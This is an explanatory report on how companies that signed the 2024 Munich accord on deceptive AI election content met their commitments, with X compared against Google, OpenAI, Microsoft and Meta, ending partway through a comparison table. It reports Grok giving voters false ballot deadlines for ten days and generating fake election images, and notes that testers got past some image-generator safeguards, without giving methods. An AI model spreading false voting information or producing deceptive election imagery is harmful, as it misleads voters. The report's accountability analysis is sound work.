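# How signatories of the 2024 Munich AI elections accord kept their promises, and how X compared

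## What the companies promised and what they reported in 2024

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary agreement to counter AI fakes aimed at voters. Twenty technology companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials. More than 40 countries, with over four billion people, were due to vote that year. The AI Elections Accord's launch press release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists the first signatories. Six ran social or video platforms (X, TikTok, Meta, Snap, LinkedIn and Google, which owns YouTube), and five were AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI, Inflection AI and ElevenLabs). The other nine were Microsoft, Amazon, Adobe, IBM, the chip designer Arm, the security companies McAfee and Trend Micro, Nota,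 which makes AI tools for newsrooms, and Truepic, which makes software for authenticating photos.

Seven more companies joined later: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. The final list, the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, has 27 companies. It includes X, the social network formerly called Twitter, but not xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that people can use inside X and that later also generated images.

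X's signature came as a surprise. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that an earlier announcement of the pending accord had not mentioned X, and that Musk had sharply cut the company's content moderation teams after buying it. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, promised in the launch release that X would work with its peers against AI threats "while also protecting free speech and maximizing transparency."

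### The text of the accord

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers a fairly narrow category, which it calls deceptive AI election content. This means convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that either falsify how a candidate, election official or other key figure in an election looks, sounds or acts, or give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The definition excludes written text, so a chatbot's wrong answer about a polling date does not count. It also excludes "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing tools, although the signatories acknowledged that these can serve the same purposes. The accord does not cover research models and demos, or products mainly for business customers.

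Within that scope, the signatories set seven goals. Prevention means taking reasonable precautions so that people cannot easily generate such content on purpose. Provenance means attaching signals that identify where content came from, when this is appropriate and technically feasible. Detection means trying to spot deceptive content or recognise authentic content, partly by reading those signals across platforms. Responsive protection means reacting quickly and proportionately to incidents, and evaluation means working together to learn from them. Public awareness means teaching people how to avoid being fooled. Resilience, the broadest goal, covers defensive tools and programmes for society at large, from AI literacy courses to open-source software.

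To pursue these goals, the companies committed to eight steps "through 2024":

1. Develop and implement technology that reduces the risk, such as classifiers (programs that estimate whether AI made a file), watermarks and signed metadata, and work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated media.
2. Assess their own AI models for the risks they pose.
3. Seek to detect deceptive AI election content on their platforms.
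4. Seek to address appropriately what they detect, for instance with published policies and contextual information, while safeguarding satire, art, education and political expression.
5. Share best practices with other companies, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Be transparent to the public about how they deal with such content.
7. Keep engaging with civil society organisations, academics and other experts.
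8. Support public awareness and resilience.

Reviewers later rated the companies on these eight commitments, not the seven goals. The main review is *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

The wording gives the companies a lot of discretion. A platform that "seeks to detect" fakes and finds few has arguably kept its promise. Most of the concrete measures are examples of what a company might do. O'Brien and Swenson pointed out at the time that the signatories did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the omission to them, saying that each company has its own content policies and nobody was trying to impose "a straitjacket". The commitments also apply only where they fit a company's services, which is sensible because the signatories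 include both TikTok and a chip designer.

The accord contains no duty to report progress, no metric, no audit and no penalty. The Brennan Center noted the lack of a reporting mechanism and benchmarks in an early analysis. As convener, the Munich Security Conference coordinates the signatories and has organised meetings for them, according to its *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, but the accord gives it no power to check on them. The sixth commitment, on transparency, comes closest to a reporting duty, but publishing a policy is one example of how to comply, and the text sets no date or format. A signatory could therefore skip every progress report without breaking a specific term of the accord.

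Much of what the companies later reported under the first commitment concerns provenance data, meaning information attached to a file that shows where it came from and whether AI made it. The main open standard comes from an industry coalition, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and both are known as C2PA. In a letter to the US Senate, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, explained that a C2PA credential uses cryptography to encode details about a file's origin (Makanju, 2024). The tool that makes an image attaches the credential, and a platform that supports the standard can read it and show a label. Cameras and news organisations can also use credentials to authenticate real pictures. A watermark is instead a signal within the sound or image itself, which people do not notice but the right software can detect. Makanju acknowledged that all these techniques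 have limits and that metadata depends on platforms across the industry adopting it. Even if an AI company attaches a credential to every image it produces, voters will not see a label on a site that ignores the credential.

### Senator Warner's questions and X's answer

The first public test of the accord came on 14 May 2024, when Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories and gave them until 24 May to answer nine questions. *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), published by Warner's office, lists them in full. Warner asked about content credentials and labels, public education, resources for journalists and civil society, and work with candidates and election officials. He also asked about detection tools and how victims of impersonation could report it, with one version for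 platforms and another for makers of generative AI. Finally, he asked whether platforms were sharing information about harmful AI content and would join a common database of it.

Senator Mark Warner made the replies public on 7 August. Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) counted 19 replies to 24 letters. Warner's office had named 26 recipients, every eventual signatory except Zefr, but Microsoft (2024) covered LinkedIn and GitHub in its own reply, which probably explains the count of 24. The office's release, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), now links to 20 replies. The extra one is from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company that was not on the list MeriTalk (2024) published at the time, and its file is dated 8 August. Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp and Nota did not answer.

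X replied in a letter dated 7 June from Wifredo Fernández, its head of government affairs for the US and Canada. The letter was two weeks late, but OpenAI, Google and Meta also missed the deadline. Fernández (2024) covered AI in a single paragraph. He reported how much X's users talk about AI (over 10 billion impressions in a year). He also said X was working on features that would let users label their own posts as AI-generated, and was "exploring product interventions" to help it detect AI-generated content. Four months after signing the accord, X described both as unfinished.

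X did have general rules, including a manipulated-media policy that covers synthetic, altered or out-of-context media. To break the policy, the media must be significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated, or shared deceptively or with false context. The post must also be likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. X may then delete or label the post and lock or suspend the account. Fernández also wrote that X would label deepfakes that "a credible source" had debunked, which suggests that X would not apply such a label until someone had exposed the fake.

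A separate civic integrity policy forbids posts that suppress turnout, mislead people about when, where or how to vote, or incite violence during an election. It covers the second half of the accord's definition, whether or not AI made the post. Fernández described the sanction as a visible label and a block on sharing, liking, reposting and bookmarking. Other rules ban impersonation and fake identities, including accounts that use a computer-generated picture of a person who does not exist. People can report impersonation through X's help centre or from the impersonator's profile.

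The longest part of the letter concerns Community Notes, X's system for adding context under posts. Anyone who signs up as a contributor can propose or rate a note. A note appears only when contributors who have disagreed in past ratings both find it helpful, so one political camp cannot get a note shown just by outnumbering the other. X's staff do not write or choose the notes. Experienced contributors can also attach a note to an image instead of a single post, and X's software then shows it on other posts with the same image. This helps with deepfakes because thousands of accounts can share copies of one picture. The letter is a little unclear about video. Fernández wrote of matching reused videos, but also wrote that the feature supported only posts with a single image, with video still to come.

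Fernández gave many figures for the system:

- It had over 500,000 contributors in 70 countries.
- X showed more than 37,000 notes in 2023, and users saw them over 14 billion times. In the first four months of 2024 it showed more than 29,000, with over 9 billion views.
- About 3,500 image notes were appearing on over 331,000 posts.
- In one outside study users reposted a post 61% less often after it received a note. Another found a drop of around 50% in reposts and an 80% rise in deletions.
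- In the first days of the Israel-Hamas conflict, the median note appeared five hours after the post.

These numbers describe a large system supported by some outside evidence. They provide little information about deceptive AI content in elections, the accord's subject, because Fernández did not separate AI-generated content from other misleading posts, or elections from other topics. The reposting studies also cover only posts that received a note, so they would exclude a deceptive clip on which contributors could not agree.

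The letter is more specific about contacts with officials. Fernández wrote that X had held webinars for secretaries of state and state election directors, who would have direct channels for reporting violations. X was also taking part in election exercises with local officials in several states and bringing state attorneys general onto its portal for reporting illegal content. In Europe, according to the letter, X was in regular contact with the European Commission and had offered national regulators an emergency channel and partner organisations refresher training.

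Fernández never mentioned Grok, although Warner's eighth question was addressed to companies that offer generative AI products and X had one in its app, made by its sister company xAI. In X's defence, the accord's definition leaves out written text, and xAI had not signed. But other companies read Warner's request more broadly. Makanju reported that ChatGPT sent Americans who asked where to vote to CanIVote.org, a site OpenAI had chosen with the National Association of Secretaries of State, and Anthropic described a similar redirect for Claude. The X letter also does not cover C2PA or the common database, apart from a closing promise to keep exploring ways to collaborate with other signatories.

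The contrast with OpenAI and Microsoft on provenance is sharp. OpenAI had put C2PA metadata on images from its generator DALL·E 3 and was testing a classifier to recognise them, though Makanju conceded that some edits could weaken the classifier and that it was less reliable at telling DALL·E images from those of other AI models. Microsoft reported that it attached content credentials to every image from Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot. It had also opened a portal where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves on Microsoft services. Both companies make image generators, so the first commitment applies more directly to them than to a social network. But platforms are responsible for reading credentials and labelling files, and LinkedIn had begun to do this.

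In the companies' replies, Warner credited many with clear policies and with testing their models before release, but found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He saw little sustained work with local media, civic institutions and election officials, and was disappointed that few companies gave victims of impersonation clear ways to report it and get redress. He was most worried by the lack of robust, standardised information-sharing between companies, with under 100 days to go before the presidential election.

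Warner did not single out X, and some of his complaints do not fit it. X had described a way to report impersonation and a fair amount of work with election officials. The criticism about enforcement does fit, because Fernández gave no staffing figure and no count of posts that X had labelled or removed under its manipulated-media or civic integrity rules. Meta (2024), by comparison, told Warner that around 40,000 people worked on safety and security at the company and that it had invested more than $20 billion in the area since 2016, but those totals cover all of Meta's safety work, not only its work on election deepfakes.

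### The September progress page

The signatories ran the second round of reporting themselves. In September 2024 the accord's website published the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), where companies described what they had done since February. Fourteen of the 27 signatories have an entry, but X does not. The table compares this round with Warner's, with LinkedIn and GitHub counted as having replied to the senator through Microsoft.

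| | Posted in September | Did not post in September |
|---|---|---|
| Replied to Warner | Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, GitHub, Google, LG AI Research, LinkedIn, McAfee, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, Truepic | Amazon, Arm, IBM, Intuit, Snap, Stability AI, Trend Micro, TrueMedia, X |
| No reply to Warner | Nota | Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp, Zefr (not among the recipients) |

The Brennan Center wrote in its 2025 brief that less than half of the companies provided a progress report for the website. This appears to be a mistake, because 14 of the 27 did, and the Brennan Center's own rating sheets record entries from the same 14. X was one of the 13 companies that did not provide a report, along with Amazon, IBM and Snap. Its absence stands out more among the big social platforms, since Meta, TikTok and Google (for YouTube) all posted reports.

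Those entries describe working labels of the kind that X had called unfinished in June. Google reported that YouTube required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic material, and that it put a more prominent label on the video player for videos about elections. Since May, Meta had been labelling images from other companies' generators when it detected industry-standard signals in them. It also required users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic audio that they had digitally created or altered. According to the same entry, Meta was making the "AI info" label less prominent on content that AI tools had only edited, by moving it into the post's menu.

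Microsoft gave the most figures. It said it had held more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants, and that its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people. OpenAI reported that it now added C2PA metadata to all images created or edited with DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and through its API.

The companies wrote these entries themselves, nobody else checked them, and they vary greatly in substance. LG AI Research led with a workplace assistant for LG's own employees, although the accord excludes products mainly for business use. Nota's entry is a short paragraph, mostly about new customers for its software. The fuller entries describe tools, rules and training, but none of the entries includes a figure for how much deceptive AI election content the company found or took down, so readers can't tell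 from the page whether YouTube's labels or Microsoft's training kept any fakes from voters. X provided even less information. Its June letter was its only contribution to either round, and the September page has no update on whether X had introduced the AI labels it was developing.

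## What X and the other signatories did during the 2024 elections

In June 2024, X wrote to Senator Warner that it was still working on AI labels and ways to detect AI-generated content. Seven weeks later, its owner posted a video that used a clone of a presidential candidate's voice.

### The Harris video

On Friday 26 July 2024, Elon Musk shared a video that looked like a campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then the likely Democratic nominee. Chris Kohls, a YouTuber who posts as Mr Reagan, had taken many of the pictures from a real Harris advertisement and replaced the narration with an AI imitation of her voice. The fake voice calls Harris a diversity hire and says she knows nothing about running the country. Kohls labelled the video a parody on both YouTube and X. Musk's caption was only "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. X's counter showed 130 million views within days, according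 to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, an Associated Press story.

X's manipulated-media policy exempts memes and satire unless they cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". So whether Musk broke the rule depends on how many people the voice fooled, and experts who spoke to the Associated Press disagreed on that. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, called the voice very good but thought most people would not believe it was Harris. Rob Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was certain that most viewers would not take the video for a joke. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary concluded that Musk had "ostensibly violated" the policy.

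The Independent pointed out that media that breaks the policy must be labelled or deleted. X did neither. Community Notes contributors proposed several notes on Friday night, including one identifying the video as AI-generated, but none was visible on Musk's post by Sunday afternoon. Late on Sunday, Musk pinned Kohls's original post to his profile and made a pun about parody not being a crime.

The video used convincing AI audio of a candidate, so whether the accord covered it depends only on whether it was deceptive. The accord's safeguard for satire gave X a decent reason not to delete the video, but no reason to leave it unlabelled, because adding context is one of the remedies the accord suggests. X could have kept the joke online with a line under the post stating that AI had produced the voice. X's own contributors had identified the video within hours, so detection was hardly the obstacle.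 This is the 2024 episode in which X most clearly fell short of its fourth commitment, to appropriately address the deceptive content it detects.

### Grok's false ballot deadlines

Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July. Within hours, Grok was producing an answer that wrongly listed nine states as past their ballot deadlines. All nine still had time to change the presidential candidates on their ballots. Only paying X subscribers could use Grok, but screenshots of the answer reached millions of people on several social networks. Grok kept repeating the error until 31 July.

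Five secretaries of state, the officials who oversee elections in Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, complained to Musk in a letter on 5 August (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). They accepted that chatbots make mistakes, and asked for Grok to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, as ChatGPT already did. Later that month, X added a line above Grok's election answers that pointed users to Vote.gov instead. The secretaries called both sites trustworthy and thanked X for the change, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn*. X did not comment.

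The accord covered none of this because its definition leaves out written text. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is an image, but it hardly counts as AI-generated imagery. X fixed the problem, but it took ten days to correct the answer and added the link only after the officials' letter.

### Grok's image generator

On 13 August 2024, twelve weeks before the US election, Grok began generating images for paying X users. Reporters and researchers tested it almost immediately.

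In *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024), NPR obtained images from Grok that resembled security-camera footage of people stuffing ballot drop boxes, and others that showed Harris and Donald Trump with firearms. The images had visible flaws, such as garbled text, and Grok struggled with Harris's face. ChatGPT refused the same drop-box request. More limits were added to Grok during that week, and by Friday it had stopped producing images of people with guns on request, although NPR could still get round the restriction. An activist who tried the tool saw a message directing users to a government election site, but NPR did not see it when it repeated the request.

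NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news stories, ran the most useful comparison because it asked three generators for the same 20 images, each supporting a false news story. Brewster and Rubinson (2024) reported in *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* that Grok produced 16 of the images, Midjourney nine and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 two. Well under half of the requests concerned elections or candidates, so the totals are a rougher guide to election fakes than the individual results. Grok produced every requested picture of an American politician, while DALL·E 3 refused all of them. Grok's four refusals concerned three foreign leaders and the Gates Foundation, and the two images DALL·E 3 made had nothing to do with elections.

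The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, published its own test, *Grok AI* (2024), later in August. Grok did not reject any of CCDH's 60 requests about the election, according to The Independent's *X's AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*. But CCDH found that while Grok easily made realistic pictures of Trump, it had trouble with Harris, Tim Walz and JD Vance. CCDH also found fake images of the candidates circulating on X, including one of Harris with a million views.

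X did not defend Grok to the testers. It did not answer NPR, and its press office sent NewsGuard an automatic reply, "Busy now, please check back later." Musk had promoted Grok as the "most fun AI in the world". According to GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?*, Grok reportedly had a few restrictions, such as one on nudity, but nobody had published its content rules in detail.

### Whether the accord covered Grok's images

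The main argument for leaving Grok out is that X signed the accord and xAI did not. Black Forest Labs, a German startup that had launched only on 1 August, built the image model, and it had not signed either. On this view, X only gave customers access to other companies' products, and the second commitment, on assessing models, would have applied to nobody because none of the companies that made the tool had signed.

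The AI Elections Accord arguably covers Grok. It applies to deceptive content "created through" the signatories' "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms", and does not require a signatory to have built the model. People used Grok inside X, and X sold access to it as part of a subscription. The secretaries of state addressed their complaint to X and described Grok as "X's AI search assistant". Anyone could subscribe, and Musk was advertising the price as $8 a month, so Grok was arguably publicly accessible even though it was limited to subscribers.

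The second reading seems stronger, though the signatories never settled the question. The answer matters less because the commitments to detect and address deceptive content applied to X as the host once somebody posted a Grok picture of Harris there, regardless of who had made the generator.

Some of the most alarming images that Grok and its competitors produced in tests of this kind may have been outside the accord. A fake picture of an anonymous man stuffing a ballot box, for example, could do real damage, but it does not clearly fit the accord's definition because it neither impersonates anyone nor misinforms people about how to vote.

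### Community Notes on election posts

X relied heavily on Community Notes to correct misleading posts. On 30 October 2024, six days before the US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Rated Not Helpful*, a study of how well that had worked. Researchers downloaded more than a million notes from X's public data and kept those written between 1 January and 25 August 2024 that contained words such as "ballot" or "voter". They then kept only posts whose notes had drawn at least 150 ratings, which left 3,192 posts. Of these, 470 were in English and made checkable claims about US elections or candidates. For 283 of the 470, the researchers found an independent fact-check that rated the claim false or misleading. Users had seen those 283 posts 2.9 billion times.

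On 209 of the 283 posts in the sample, or 74%, contributors had written an accurate note that X was not showing to ordinary users. CCDH counted a note as accurate if it explained the error, linked to a reputable source and agreed with an independent fact-check. Those 209 posts had 2.2 billion views. Only 20 posts displayed a note, and it usually came late. Together, those 20 posts had about 50 million views, while their notes had just under 4 million. One note, on a false claim that Biden was having a medical emergency aboard Air Force One, took almost 16 hours to appear. On the remaining 54 posts, presumably no proposed note met CCDH's criteria.

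Keith Coleman, X's vice president in charge of Community Notes, replied that the program "maintains a high bar" so that people of different views can trust it. He said that thousands of notes on elections and politics had met that standard in 2024, and that users had seen hundreds of them tens of millions of times in the previous month. Ortutay (2024), in *X's crowd-sourced 'Community Notes' fact checks fail to address flood*, reported his reply and noted that X had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research, a case a federal judge dismissed in March 2024. X also cited academic work in its favour. One study of this kind, described in the Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, found that the notes on vaccine misinformation were accurate but reached only a fraction of the misleading posts.

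Coleman's answer and CCDH's figures are compatible. The notes X shows can be accurate even if most accurate notes stay hidden, because notes need agreement across camps, which is hardest to get on partisan claims about elections. CCDH's selection probably overstates the failure across X as a whole, since posts that attract 150 ratings are likely to be contested. But Alexios Mantzarlis, using a different method in an article for Poynter (2024), also found that few notes were shown. Of the roughly 15,000 notes from the three days before the election, fewer than 6% had reached "helpful" status. He estimated that only about 13% of these notes concerned the election.

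Most of this was outside the accord. The most common claims in CCDH's sample were that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election (79 posts) and that they were importing illegal voters (73), and neither claim takes AI to write. The Harris video is the exception. One post of it had 135 million views, and CCDH found that X had still not published an accurate note written for that post.

There is also some evidence, though only from one example, that X's feature for copying notes to matching images missed the kind of fake it should catch. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) traced an AI image of Trump at a cookout that had a note on one post but not on two earlier ones, which had up to 369,500 views.

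### Image generators at the other companies

The same CCDH report from March covers two of the other four companies. Its researchers gave 40 requests about the US election to each of four image generators: ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator, Midjourney, and DreamStudio from Stability AI, which had also signed the accord. Half of the requests were for images of candidates in compromising situations, and half were for scenes suggesting fraud or intimidation at the polls. A tool failed if it produced a realistic, misleading image in either of two rounds. In the second round, the researchers tried to get past the tool's safeguards.

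| Share of requests that produced a misleading image | All | Candidates | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 28% | 0% | 55% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| Midjourney (not a signatory) | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The 30% for DreamStudio is calculated from its other two figures. OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools blocked every candidate image, the accord's central concern, but did badly on voting scenes, many of which the accord may not cover. Microsoft's tool had the worst record of the four on voting. DreamStudio's fairly low rate somewhat overstates its safeguards, because it rarely refused requests and often failed only because its pictures looked unrealistic. CCDH ran the tests in February, the month the accord was signed, so they provide a baseline but cannot show what the accord changed.

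In a larger study, *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned news headlines about eight politicians into 400 requests. They sent these to three services every week from August to the end of November, for a total of 7,200 requests to each. OpenAI's service blocked 17%, but this understates its moderation because it also automatically rewrote the rest before passing them to DALL·E 3. Only 1% of the rewritten requests still contained a politician's name. For example, a request for Walz on the campaign trail became one for an unnamed male politician. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its block rate jumped to about 64% with no announced change of policy. It relaxed its blocking again two weeks after the election. StarryAI, which was not a signatory, blocked nothing.

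OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before the election ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz. Clegg (2024) reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that Meta's Imagine generator refused 590,000 requests for images of the same five people over the same month. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and neither company said how many such requests got through or how many were attempts at deception. Many must have been jokes. The outside tests at least support OpenAI's claim that its tools usually refused to depict candidates. Meta's generator was not in any of the comparisons above, so they can't corroborate its figure or its statement on the AI Elections Accord progress page that Imagine put a visible label and an invisible watermark on photorealistic images.

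Those comparisons also left out Google's image generator. Google had paused image generation in its Gemini chatbot early in 2024 after the chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Black versions of America's founders (Fortune, 2024).

### Chatbots at the other companies

Other chatbots besides Grok also got voting rules wrong. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study, had about 40 election officials, journalists and AI experts rate 130 answers from five models. All five failed a question about whether Texans may wear campaign clothing to vote, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. More than half of the answers were inaccurate and 40% were harmful, and the inaccurate share exceeded 60% for both Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2, according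 to The Star's *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024). Proof News asked the same questions again in mid-March, a month after the signing. Its *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* reported that the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, still gave inaccurate answers at alarming rates.

European tests gave similar results. Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* describes a study of chatbots' answers to questions in ten languages about the European Parliament election. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each gave 27 wrong or partly wrong answers out of 100.

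Google and Microsoft then set their chatbots to refuse election questions. According to AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, they did this after its investigations and a request for information from the European Commission, so outside pressure probably influenced them more than the accord did. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) audited these refusals in ten languages for the European and US elections. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* reports that in this audit Gemini refused 98% of the time and Copilot 50%, while the web version of ChatGPT had no additional safeguard for elections. Copilot refused 90% of English questions about the European election but 28% of German ones. The version of Gemini that Google offers to software developers lacked the safeguard.

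Refusing to answer election questions prevents wrong answers but doesn't give people the right ones. OpenAI preferred to refer people to other sources, and by its own count about a million ChatGPT responses sent people to CanIVote.org in the month before the US election. In August 2024, Oliver Marsh, head of tech research at the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, judged ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot unreliable on German state elections. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, Microsoft substantially improved Copilot's safeguards in German in response to the group's research. The accord didn't cover these chatbots' answers, or Grok's answers about ballot deadlines, because they were text. Judged on chatbots alone, X looks typical of a group of signatories that performed poorly.

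### How much deceptive AI content there was

Meta published the best-known estimate of the problem's scale. Clegg wrote in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation on Meta's services during the year's major elections. He concluded that the feared wave of deepfakes had not arrived and that Meta's existing policies had been enough.

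This is Meta's own figure, and it is a share of what fact-checkers rated, so it misses fakes that nobody sent to them or recognised. According to Rappler, Clegg had admitted that Meta's detection of AI content was imperfect and that people could tamper with the watermarks it relied on. The figure also counts items, not views, and PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024) observed that Clegg did not discuss how many people saw them. That matters because a single post can reach a large audience, and one post of the Harris video had more than 130 million views. Clegg added that fake election videos linked to Russia had appeared on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps, which may well be true, but he was speaking for a competitor.

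Outsiders cannot recalculate Meta's 1% or either company's count of refused images. AI Forensics wrote in *Searching for Moderation* that OpenAI's claims about election safeguards were impossible to verify because the company lacked transparency and did not give researchers access to data. X did better here because it publishes all Community Notes, including those it never shows, with their ratings and status, and updates the files daily. CCDH based its criticism of X on those files.

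## The 2025 reviews and X's rating beside Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta

In May 2024, Dave Leichtman of Microsoft said he hoped the Brennan Center would agree after the election that the companies had done a good job, according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). The Brennan Center published its assessment on 13 February 2025, three days before the accord's first anniversary. It rated all 27 signatories on the eight commitments and found that several had given evidence of progress, but that many had reported little and outsiders often could not verify the companies' claims.

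### How the ratings work

The Brennan Center used three rounds of reporting: the replies to Senator Warner, the September progress page, and the responses to its own request. Abdiaziz Ahmed, a technology policy strategist there, emailed that request to the companies in December 2024. He asked each for a written statement by 16 January 2025 of the specific actions it had taken, preferably commitment by commitment. Twelve companies responded, some of them late, but X and Meta did not. The Brennan Center published the emails in a file that opens with Amazon's reply, Schrantz (2025).

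Reviewers then marked each company on each commitment, separately for each round. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) defines the three marks:

- "Met" means that the company claimed specific actions covering the full breadth of the commitment. In practice, it had to report most of the example actions in the accord.
- "Partially met" means that it gave some evidence but left out important parts or details.
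- "Not met" means that it reported nothing on the commitment, either because it skipped the subject or because it filed no report at all.

Reviewers were stricter where the accord's wording is binding ("by sharing best practices") than where it only offers suggestions ("this might include"). They marked a commitment as not applicable if the company said it didn't apply or if the company's products made it irrelevant. For example, they didn't expect Arm, a chip designer, to have a policy on deepfakes.

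The reviewers assumed good faith. They read the companies' reports and any pages linked in them, but did not check the claims against outside information. For the composite rating, they used each company's best mark on each commitment across the three rounds. This helped X, because a company that answered Warner well and reported nothing afterwards kept its high marks.

### The overall results

About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, which would be 22 of the 26 he wrote to. Fewer than half answered the Brennan Center. Companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments across the three rounds, and 75% in their replies to Warner. Both averages measure coverage, so a vague sentence about a commitment counts as much as a detailed account.

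The composite ratings in the Brennan Center's company sheets add up to 75 commitments met, 59 partially met, 62 not met and 20 not applicable. The median signatory was rated as meeting only two. Filing reports did not guarantee a good rating. LG AI Research, one of six companies that took part in all three rounds, was rated as meeting none of its commitments, partially meeting seven and not meeting one.

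The composite ratings for X and the four companies most often compared with it are as follows.

| Commitment | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft | Meta | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology to reduce risk | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| 2. Assessing models | Met | Met | Not met | Partial | Not met |
| 3. Detecting deceptive content | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partial |
| 4. Addressing deceptive content | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
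| 5. Cross-industry work | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| 6. Transparency to the public | Met | Met | Partial | Met | Partial |
| 7. Engaging civil society and experts | Met | Met | Met | Partial | Partial |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partial |
| **Total met** | **8** | **8** | **6** | **6** | **1** |

Microsoft lost marks because it never mentioned risk evaluations of its existing models and published no reports on the deceptive election content it had removed. Meta mentioned extensive red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave) but gave no details or examples about elections. It also didn't explain how its partnerships reduced the risk from deceptive AI election content.

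### Why X got its marks

All of X's marks are based on the letter Fernández sent to Warner in June 2024. X received its one "met" for addressing deceptive content. The reviewers listed its rules on manipulated media, election interference, impersonation and spam, as well as Community Notes.

The reviewers rated X "partially met" on four commitments. On detection, they credited its safety teams, its reporting channel for impersonation and its direct channels for election officials, but found no mention of detection technology or of reading provenance data. The Brennan Center's main article used X as an example of vague reporting, quoting the letter's claim that X's safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation. On transparency, X got credit for letting anyone inspect the Community Notes algorithm and giving researchers access to evaluate the system. But it didn't report anything specific to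 deceptive AI election content, any removals or any research on provenance.

On engagement with experts, the reviewers noted X's work with election officials and the European Commission, but objected that X had not described working with civil society or academia. That is a little harsh, since their notes also mention that X offered refresher training to partner organisations in Europe, although training partners to use X's tools is different from asking for their advice. On public awareness, the reviewers counted Community Notes but found no education campaigns.

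X's three "not met" marks are for technology, model assessment and cross-industry work. The reviewers explained each by saying that X had not addressed the commitment. That isn't quite accurate for technology, because Fernández had mentioned X's unfinished work on AI labels and detection. X arguably deserved "partially met", the mark Inflection AI got on the same commitment after telling the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system but was researching several methods.

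X's mark for model assessment is also debatable. The reviewers treated this commitment as not applicable to McAfee and Truepic, and X could have argued in its letter that Grok was xAI's model, but it did not. On cross-industry work, X only promised, at the end of its letter, to keep exploring collaboration, and the reviewers marked this "not met". Trend Micro, which said it was "potentially open" to sharing information, got the same mark, so the reviewers were at least consistent there.

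If technology were re-rated "partially met" and model assessment "not applicable", X's record would look better, with five commitments partially met and one not met, but X would still have only one commitment met.

### Comparing the replies to Warner

The composite ratings gave the other companies an advantage because X reported only once, while Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported three times and Meta twice. A fairer comparison uses only the replies to Warner, which all of them sent within a few weeks of each other. The comparison below also includes TikTok and Snap because, like X, they run social platforms.

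| Replies to Warner only | Met | Partially met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| TikTok | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 1 |
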